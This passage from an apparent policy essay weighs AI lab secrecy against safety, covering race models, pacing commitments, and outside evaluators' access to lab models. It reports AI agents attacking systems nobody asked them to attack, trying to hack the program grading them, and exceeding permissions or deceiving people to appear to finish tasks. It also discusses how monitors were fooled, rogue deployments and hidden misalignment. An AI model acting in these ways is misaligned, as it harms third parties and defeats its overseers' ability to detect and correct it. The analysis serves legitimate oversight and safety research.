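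Chips could explain that gap without any help from secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods triple effective computing power each year and that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Together they give a factor of 15 a year, so a six-month lag corresponds to the square root of 15, or about 3.9. A follower that knew every method but had only a quarter of the leader's computing power would therefore be six months behind. In general, if a follower is *L* years behind and the leader has *C* times as much computing power, the leader's methods are better by a factor of

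15^*L* / *C*

The table converts this factor into time, at a threefold improvement a year.

| Follower's computing power | Methods, if six months behind overall | Methods, if a year behind overall |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 15 months behind | 30 months behind |
| Half | 7 months behind | 22 months behind |
| A quarter | About level | 14 months behind |
| A tenth | 10 months ahead | 4 months behind |

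DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with about a tenth of the computing power and budget of competing American models, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. But DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Still, if Chinese labs really have stayed six months behind with a tenth of the computing power, American secrecy has denied them very little. They may also have made up some of the difference by distilling American models, in which case they gained part of the advantage through American labs' own products.

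Correcting the calculation's weaknesses would favour Aschenbrenner. It compares released models, while Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have far stronger unreleased ones. A follower that tunes its models to benchmarks will also look closer to the leader than it is. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lag now represents as much progress as a year's lag did before, so the right-hand column applies. A follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power would then be behind in methods by what used to be 14 months of progress. Secrecy may therefore have started to matter more in 2026, but the wide gap that Aschenbrenner predicted had not appeared among released models.

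Limits on chips, including export controls, also reduce the damage after a secret leaks. A stolen training method is worth little to a group that can't afford to train a large model, although the group might sell it to someone who can. China has enough chips to use much of what it might steal, but it has fewer than the American labs, so it would have to choose what to try.

### What partial security buys

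Most labs will have partial security for the next few years, around levels 3 and 4. This keeps out criminals, terrorists and less capable states, which is a large benefit for weights, since anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards. It also makes theft harder for the strongest states. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 operations a year of the size that level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the size that only level 5 should stop. To steal from a lab at level 4, such a state would have to use one of that handful and give up something else it wanted badly. In 2024 a state might have decided against the theft, but it would be much less likely to do so if it thought the lab was about to automate AI research.

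Partial security is more likely to hold over a short period. Suppose a state has a 50% chance each year of stealing a lab's weights under loose security and a 20% chance under tighter security. If AGI is a year away, tighter security raises the chance that the weights are still safe when it arrives from 50% to 80%. If AGI is five years away, the chance rises from 3% to 33%, so the lab will probably lose them anyway. This supports the view that closure makes more sense as AGI gets closer, provided that the state does not also try much harder to steal the weights. If it does, the 20% could rise to 50%, and the lab's restrictions would only have kept the yearly risk at its original level.

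Keeping an algorithmic idea secret mostly just delays rivals. The delay may be only a few months when a product reveals that something is possible, as with reasoning models, and longer for a training technique that leaves no visible trace. The delay can matter a great deal if the lab is about to speed up its research and the rival isn't.

Not publishing shuts out universities, start-ups and law-abiding competitors, who depend on papers, more reliably than it shuts out a state with spies, as Soviet espionage at Los Alamos showed. If China is the rival that matters, a lab that stops publishing but stays at level 3 loses much of the help it gets from outsiders and still can't count on keeping its ideas from China. For a good chance of stopping even China's standard operations, the lab would need to protect its ideas as well as its weights at level 4, which includes isolated networks, shielded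 rooms and controls on its researchers' travel.

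## Whether a protected lead is used for safety

A lab that keeps its research secret gains a lead over its rivals. The sixth premise of the case for closure is that the lab will use the extra time to make its AI safe, but it could just as easily use that time to extend its lead.

### What a lead makes possible

Bostrom feared that no developer in a close race could stop for six months of final safety work without giving up first place. He added that a safe system might also perform worse. If it ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a lab in a close race couldn't use it and stay competitive. A lab with a long lead could run the slower system while it looked for better safety methods or negotiated an agreement to prevent the launch of unsafe systems.

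If safety slows a lab's research, the lead runs out gradually. A lab that is a year ahead and then works at half its rival's speed stays ahead for two years. At a hundredth of its rival's speed, it stays ahead for just over a year, barely longer than if it had stopped.

Bostrom also worried about the number of rivals. A single careless lab could cause a disaster. If each lab close behind the leader independently has a 90% chance of waiting for adequate safeguards, the chance that they all wait is 73% with three labs and 35% with ten. Publishing methods brings more labs close to the frontier.

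Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave room for safety work, but one or two months would not. Real leads fall in between. In November, Amodei said American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On those figures, a six-month pause would usually put the leading lab behind another American lab and could use up most or all of the lead over China. Better security against Chinese spies would help protect only the lead over China.

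### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety as a simple game. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

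A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Skill decides most races when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

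If everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is

*s* = lead / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the gap in capability between the winner and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by at least the size of the lead. At the level the formula gives, that extra danger cancels out what the runner-up would gain by winning, so it has no reason to try.

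In its simplest form, the argument for protecting a lead is that a larger lead lowers the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.25 leaves a 75% risk, and a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50% risk. But halving the enmity improves safety by the same amount as doubling the lead.

The table gives the risk of disaster, worked out from the formulas, for three states of knowledge.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
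|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, µ at 2 and an enmity of 1, this knowledge leads a team that is narrowly ahead to take fewer precautions and a team that is far ahead to take more. These effects would cancel on average, but a leader more than 1 ahead is already completely safe, so any further lead adds no safety.

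That result is a problem for anyone who wants labs to hide their methods but disclose what their models can do, but it is weaker than it looks. The 0% figures apply only if teams don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but labs in 2026 test their models constantly. The realistic comparison is therefore between the last two columns. In these examples, public knowledge adds at most eight or nine percentage points to the risk, and in one of them it lowers the risk. The game also leaves out agreements between teams. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and labs that can't see each other's progress would struggle to settle on a common pace.

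If publishing methods gives every team the same algorithms, their capabilities bunch together, as they do when µ is small. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 0.5, cutting µ from 2 to 0.5 raises the risk from 19% to 78% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 23% to 67% if capabilities are public. The game therefore supports Bostrom's fear of shared methods much more strongly than it supports hiding what models can do.

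Teams in the game always know how safe their own systems are, but a real lab could be badly wrong about this, and then a long lead might not help it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project opposes secret training for a related reason.

### How secrecy can make the race worse

When labs hide their progress, each has to guess how far ahead it is. A leader that overestimates its rivals skips precautions it had time for. In the game with two teams, µ at 2 and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1 and a rival at 0.1 could choose a safety level of 0.9, but it chooses 0.5 if it doesn't know the rival's capability.

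Leaders can also underestimate their rivals, as the CIA did just before the first Soviet bomb test. A lab that made a similar mistake might begin a long pause and lose its lead halfway through.

Strong security could also give everyone more reason to race. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so AGI would need philanthropic funding. If theft were impossible, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would invest enormous sums to be first. Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion to a company that keeps it and nothing to a company that loses it to thieves. If better security raises the chance of keeping it from 20% to 80%, the most the company should be willing to spend rises from $200 billion to $800 billion.

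The post also raises a puzzle that counts against this reasoning. Several governments could probably have stolen OpenAI's models, yet the company raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI. This is probably because theft destroys much less of a model's value than the argument assumes. A thief would need chips to run the model and would struggle to win over the lab's customers, who start paying long before anyone reaches AGI. The argument is stronger for governments, which want AI partly for power over rivals and lose much of that power if the rivals have a copy.

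Security lengthens the lead in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, but it may also raise the enmity, because a team that can no longer copy the winner has more to lose by coming second. If the lead grows from 0.25 to 0.4 while the enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader takes more risks despite its longer lead, and its safety falls from 50% to 40%.

Pausing for safety work does not slow a lab's rivals. Each month of the pause brings them a month closer, and they may speed up if they suspect a secret project, much as Soviet physicists drew conclusions from their American colleagues' silence in 1940. A protected lead gives the lab some time, but if it pauses for longer than that, it will lose the lead unless its rivals slow down too.

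### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic introduced a policy of pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise applied whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in a new version of the policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

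Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models existed by the time they were finished. The US government had also done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, so keeping the promise could have meant stopping indefinitely.

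Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believed that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit. That freedom gives outsiders much less assurance than a promise, because they can't hold the company to pausing.

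The new policy contains a promise that closely matches the sixth premise. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can make such an argument.

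Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. Secrecy across the industry would make this worse. It might give Anthropic a longer lead but make that lead harder to confirm, so the promise to delay would never take effect.

Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious in practice than its promises required. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped the promise to pause, but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the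 delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

These delays are evidence that a lab will give up revenue and some of its market lead for safety. They are weaker evidence that it will slow its research, because it can keep using a model internally while delaying the release. If the model speeds up AI research, withholding it from customers and competitors may even lengthen the lab's research lead, which matters more than its market lead.

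### Amodei's proposals for pacing

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

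He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. In his view, researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and another year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, time gained shortly before AI becomes transformative is worth more to safety research than time gained earlier. That supports restricting openness late, provided that someone uses the time for safety research.

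Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for the others. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official, writes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that AI was moving too fast. But Martin describes the labs as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors were another obstacle, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and AI stocks fell that week.

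In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block models that posed an unacceptable risk. To limit how fast AI could improve AI, it would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

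*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two smaller steps that Anthropic took by itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on safety fell short. Because the delay is partly for security, Anthropic is using some of its lead to protect the rest.

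ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of why the shares rose, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

### How much time the delays buy

Olle Häggström, who thinks the labs should stop rather than slow down, found the 14 days almost laughably short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days each time would then delay the catastrophe by 84 days. He also objected that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

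The 84-day total is right only if research stops during each wait. A lab can carry on with its previous model, so the real delay is probably shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that delay. If the lab keeps up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the full automation of AI research comes about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work comes about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

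Lifland's model implies that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The safety benefit therefore has to come mainly from what Anthropic does during the six weeks. Better security and alignment work could be well worth having, but both are hard to measure from outside the company.

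Lifland also doubts that any lead is long enough. He and his colleagues think that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slower progress, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. If they are right, the lead would be too short even if the leader used all of it for safety. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. They would have the leader resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

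Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other labs copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sometimes works. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other labs to do the same. A lab that stays ahead for the sake of safety may therefore shorten the time that all labs have for safety work.

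RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a lab believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a competitor's, dropping out is a bad bet. A shorter pause can still be worthwhile under the same estimates. If pausing carries a 10% risk of losing first place, it is worth doing as long as it raises the chance of AI going well in the lab's own hands by a little over two percentage points. At a 50% risk, it would have to raise that chance from 80% to 100%. But every lab can make this calculation, and if each believes that it is the safest, none will drop out.

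Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished the initial training of some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators would be a more reliable check, and Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. A leading lab can therefore let others check, without publishing its methods, whether it is using its time for safety.

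Anthropic has campaigned harder for caution than most of its competitors, so they would probably volunteer to give up fewer weeks than it has. Its conduct so far also can't show what any lab would do when superintelligence is close. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Amodei would not fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but might if superintelligence were only months away. By then, a pause could also lose a lab much more ground. If rivals were advancing at ten times today's pace, they could make more than a year of today's progress in six weeks.

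## What secrecy does to the detection of misaligned AI

A lab can use its lead for safety only if it can tell when its AI is unsafe. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment is especially hard to detect because the system may have a reason to hide it. Secrecy can give a lab more time to look for misalignment, but it reduces the number of people who can help.

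### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that nobody should build AGI in secret. He thought AGI could well arrive before 2030, and that its developer would hide it for months while using it to automate research. He guessed that labs were then announcing new capabilities three to nine months after first having them. He expected them to want a longer delay for AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. Fewer people would also have to keep the secret, because AI would do much of the work.

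The argument has four premises:

1. Secrecy leaves a few dozen people to work out whether the newest AI is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide what to do about it.
2. These people have strong reasons to conclude that it is aligned.
3. Some alignment failures cause the AI to hide them.
4. Once AI is more capable than people and has wide access to a lab's systems, a single hidden failure can be catastrophic.

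Kokotajlo expected the lab to bring in the White House early, partly to protect itself. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. But the White House would regard every outside expert as a possible leak, so it would consult very few.

He gave an example of the choices this group would face. Somebody might propose redesigning the system so that people could monitor its thoughts, but that would take time and money and produce a weaker system. The existing system would seem to be behaving well, and the military, the lawyers and the security team would all want to start using it. The people in charge would also prefer to believe that they had not been taking a huge risk all along.

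When an AI misunderstands an instruction, its developers can usually see the mistake. But an AI that has goals its developers don't share, and knows they would retrain it if they found out, has a reason to behave well while they are watching. Kokotajlo expected a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few failures of this kind. He compared AI developers with SpaceX, whose engineers understand their rockets in great detail and still see them explode, then correct their simulations and try again. AI developers understand their systems far less well, and they may not get a second try if an AI hides its failure.

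Kokotajlo concluded that a secret project would most likely end with a misaligned superhuman AI that its overseers believed was aligned. His premises show that this outcome is possible, but not that it is the most likely one. Its likelihood depends on how often training produces hidden failures, which nobody knows. His rough odds for different kinds of misalignment don't help much, since they add up to only 95% and include two categories he never defines.

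### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity, for much the same reasons as Bostrom and Alexander. He expected it to cause a close race that somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He came to believe that the race was happening anyway and that rivals would go nearly as fast as they could whatever the leader announced. He also expected the Chinese government to learn about a secret project through spying while the American public remained unaware of it. Stalin likewise knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

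He also stopped believing that the best protection against a tyrant was for good people to reach AGI first, because he now expected even good people to be tempted by power. For example, leaders who feared a trial for their earlier recklessness might ask their AI how to avoid one. This concern applies even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because secrecy would then leave a tiny group in command of an obedient superhuman workforce that nobody else knew about.

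Kokotajlo proposed that the public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people making decisions about them, but he did not recommend releasing model weights. Labs would publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model a lab was using internally, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He thought this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, though he said he was not confident in the argument and was even less confident in the particular proposals.

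The weakest step in the argument is the claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. That may be true of a state with good spies, but American labs probably don't spy on each other nearly as well. A lab that learned a competitor had reached AGI would find it easier to raise money and might abandon a less promising line of research. OpenAI's rivals had a reasoning model within months of o1 being announced. Publicity could therefore shrink the leader's advantage over other American companies even if it taught China nothing. How much this reduces safety depends on whether the leader would have used the lost time for safety work.

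### What outsiders need to see

Outsiders can catch only the mistakes that their access lets them see. If a lab publishes its safety methods, outsiders can find flaws in its tests or training techniques, but they can't tell whether the lab applied them properly. With access to a model, they can look for bad behaviour that the lab's own tests missed. They need internal records to learn what the model did during training or when employees used it, and the safety case to check whether the lab's conclusion follows from its evidence.

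Until recently, labs mostly gave outsiders a nearly finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, explains why that is too late. A misaligned model might do its damage while only the lab is using it, for example by corrupting its successor. Safety also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

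The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, illustrates the problem. A group of OpenAI's agents regained internet access, broke into the platform and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The agents were running an unreleased model, so a test before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI's employees had decided how to test the model, how closely to supervise it and how soon to resume training after a partial fix. This is close to Kokotajlo's first premise, except that Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police.

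Another set of incidents suggests that preparing for an outside reader can improve detection. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during three cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic had therefore overlooked this break-in for about seven months, although *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

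Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious. No outside team could read that many transcripts, and AI review is probably the only practical method. But this meant using Claude to review Claude's behavior. An outside evaluator with the same transcripts could use another company's model to review them.

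Anthropic also struggled to interpret what it had found. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, it called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of criticisms that includes the letter, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. In its September assessment, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that the targets were real. The letter fits the second premise, though one letter doesn't prove that insiders always choose the comfortable explanation.

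### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, is the broadest outside check so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

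These findings partly support Kokotajlo's third premise. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power, and covering up bad work is a much smaller problem than concealing a plan to gain power. The fourth premise did not yet hold, since the companies could still have found and stopped a large rogue deployment if they had looked for it.

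METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. One of its researchers spent weeks at the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. METR judged that the same tricks would be very difficult for current models, because they do their hard thinking in written language that monitors can read.

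That reassurance depends on how the companies build their models. If a model could reason at length in internal numbers that people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese", monitors would lose their best source of evidence. All four companies told METR that they did not use such designs. Outsiders therefore need to know about a model's architecture to judge its safety, but that architecture is also a trade secret.

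Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, describes its limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Every question in the questionnaire METR sent the companies had to have an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR needed to know what argument it wanted to make before it saw the evidence. It could ask about neuralese, which it was already worried about, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training process, which might have revealed something it hadn't thought of. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers.

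The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group inside METR could see and discuss everything. When METR could finally talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. Confidentiality had recreated Kokotajlo's problem inside METR, which was supposed to correct it. Cotra would prefer to open all AI research to everyone, but expects society will have to settle for audits.

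A questionnaire works best for problems the company already knows about. If METR had asked Anthropic in July how many break-ins its models had committed, Anthropic could have answered "three" in good faith, and only someone working through the records could have found the fourth.

### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a detailed safety case for its models as of July 15, including some it had not released. Several of its claims would each reduce the danger: the models probably can't do much in secret; they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally; and if one did misbehave, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

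In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. A year earlier, METR had also interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the 2026 review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

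Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The capability argument weakens as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards or successful alignment might carry over to later models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

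This last doubt matters because a lab can't tell how much a passed test should reassure it unless it knows what share of hidden misalignment its tests catch. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned and hiding it, and that an aligned model always passes. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If they catch only 10%, a pass lowers it only to about 18%.

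The review also contains the most direct evidence of what redaction can conceal. Anthropic left some examples out of the public report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help an attacker. But it could have published the conclusion they supported without describing the examples.

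### Evaluators inside the labs

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, along with company equipment and workspace, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

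OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. The table compares three such arrangements. Its information on the two at OpenAI comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
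|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
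| Other limits on publication | No veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains models by trial and error.

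These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers needed approval to publish pre-release results, and that it had the final say on what appeared in its own safety documents. Evaluators can now also report the limits on their work, so readers of those reports at least know that the public evidence is incomplete. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm an employee's statement, and Transluce will list every request for access and how OpenAI answered it. METR has a similar right at Anthropic, and used it when the company removed most of the key evidence from its assessment of how fast research was accelerating.

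In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics told NPR that OpenAI's new programme falls far short of it (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She wanted evaluators to interview staff because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of organisations but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

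Embedded evaluators may also be too close to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's October review was critical enough to suggest that it doesn't simply defer to Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic can end METR's access if it accepts the embarrassment.

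### Employees who object

Employees could make up for the limits on evaluators if they felt free to speak. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

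The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages, which are confidential. A company needs rules about what its staff tell visitors, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But even without knowing who was right, some of OpenAI's remaining employees will probably become more careful and say less to evaluators, who won't necessarily notice what was left out.

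Other employees have gone to journalists. Mills reported that the models many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI considered unsafe to release had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. The number of worried insiders is evidence against the idea that everyone in a secret project talks themselves into optimism. But Kokotajlo's second premise applies mainly to decision-makers, and the anonymous employees evidently felt that raising the matter internally was not enough.

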